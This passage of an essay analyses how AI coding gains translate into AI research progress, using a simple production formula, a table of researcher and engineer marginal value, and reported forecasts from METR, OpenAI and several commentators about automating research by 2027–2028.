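Simple arithmetic supports him. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.98 times faster. Researchers can partly get around this by coding more, for example by building ten versions of an idea instead of two. In the formula P = R^a × T^b, with both exponents equal to a half, eight times as much engineering output gives 2.8 times as much progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argues more carefully that a large rise in code output implies a much smaller rise in research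 output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of the overall effect. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the difference. METR had unusual access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public version doesn't separate gains in engineering from gains in ideas.

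### Will human judgement become scarcer, or go the same way?

The same doubling of progress could affect the value of people differently depending on how AI achieves it. By the same formula, the earlier lab with 50 researchers and 200 engineers makes progress of 100. AI could double that by doing the work of 600 extra engineers on its own, or by making each of the 200 engineers four times as productive.

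| | Progress | Added by one more researcher | Added by one more engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| AI works alone as 600 engineers | 200 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| AI makes each engineer four times as productive | 200 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The extra researcher becomes twice as valuable either way. The extra engineer becomes half as valuable if AI works alone, but twice as valuable if AI needs an engineer to direct it. OpenAI's figures on interventions suggest that labs are still closer to the second case on longer tasks, so training engineers could be getting more valuable even as AI writes most of their code.

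OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It reports that high-level planning still accounts for a minimal share of what its agents write, though this is weak evidence because a decision to cancel a project can be one sentence long. Lambert makes a similar forecast from experience. He says somebody has to point the models at a problem, narrow it down and correct them, and he sees no sign of this changing soon. He thinks it very unlikely that AI researchers will have nothing to do in 12 months, and suspects they may work even harder as models take on more important problems.

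The opposing forecast is that AI will automate research judgement after coding. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with other evidence. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but also that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision.

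If this forecast is right, the table will no longer be much use, because AI will add both researchers and engineers. A lab with plenty of both would gain little from hiring more of either, and the supply of chips would probably limit its progress.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI is more cautious. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), he says the published evidence doesn't strongly suggest that labs are about to automate researchers' jobs completely. He was most struck that spending by OpenAI's researchers on Codex, the company's coding agent, had been doubling every month. That trend can't continue for long, because the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day in August, and a year of monthly doublings would bring that to about $2.5 million a day. Denain would pay more attention to a sudden rise in the compute multipliers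 that pretraining teams find, but labs don't publish those figures.

Schulman describes a cycle in which a new model amazes people, and about a month later they have found where it still seems dumb. He can't predict how many more times this will happen, and the forecasts differ mostly on that number. If only one or two cycles remain, a lab that hires someone today to learn research taste over five years will be training them for a job that AI will be doing before they finish. If many remain, each new model will give the lab more proposals to sort through, and it will need more people who can tell which ones to run.
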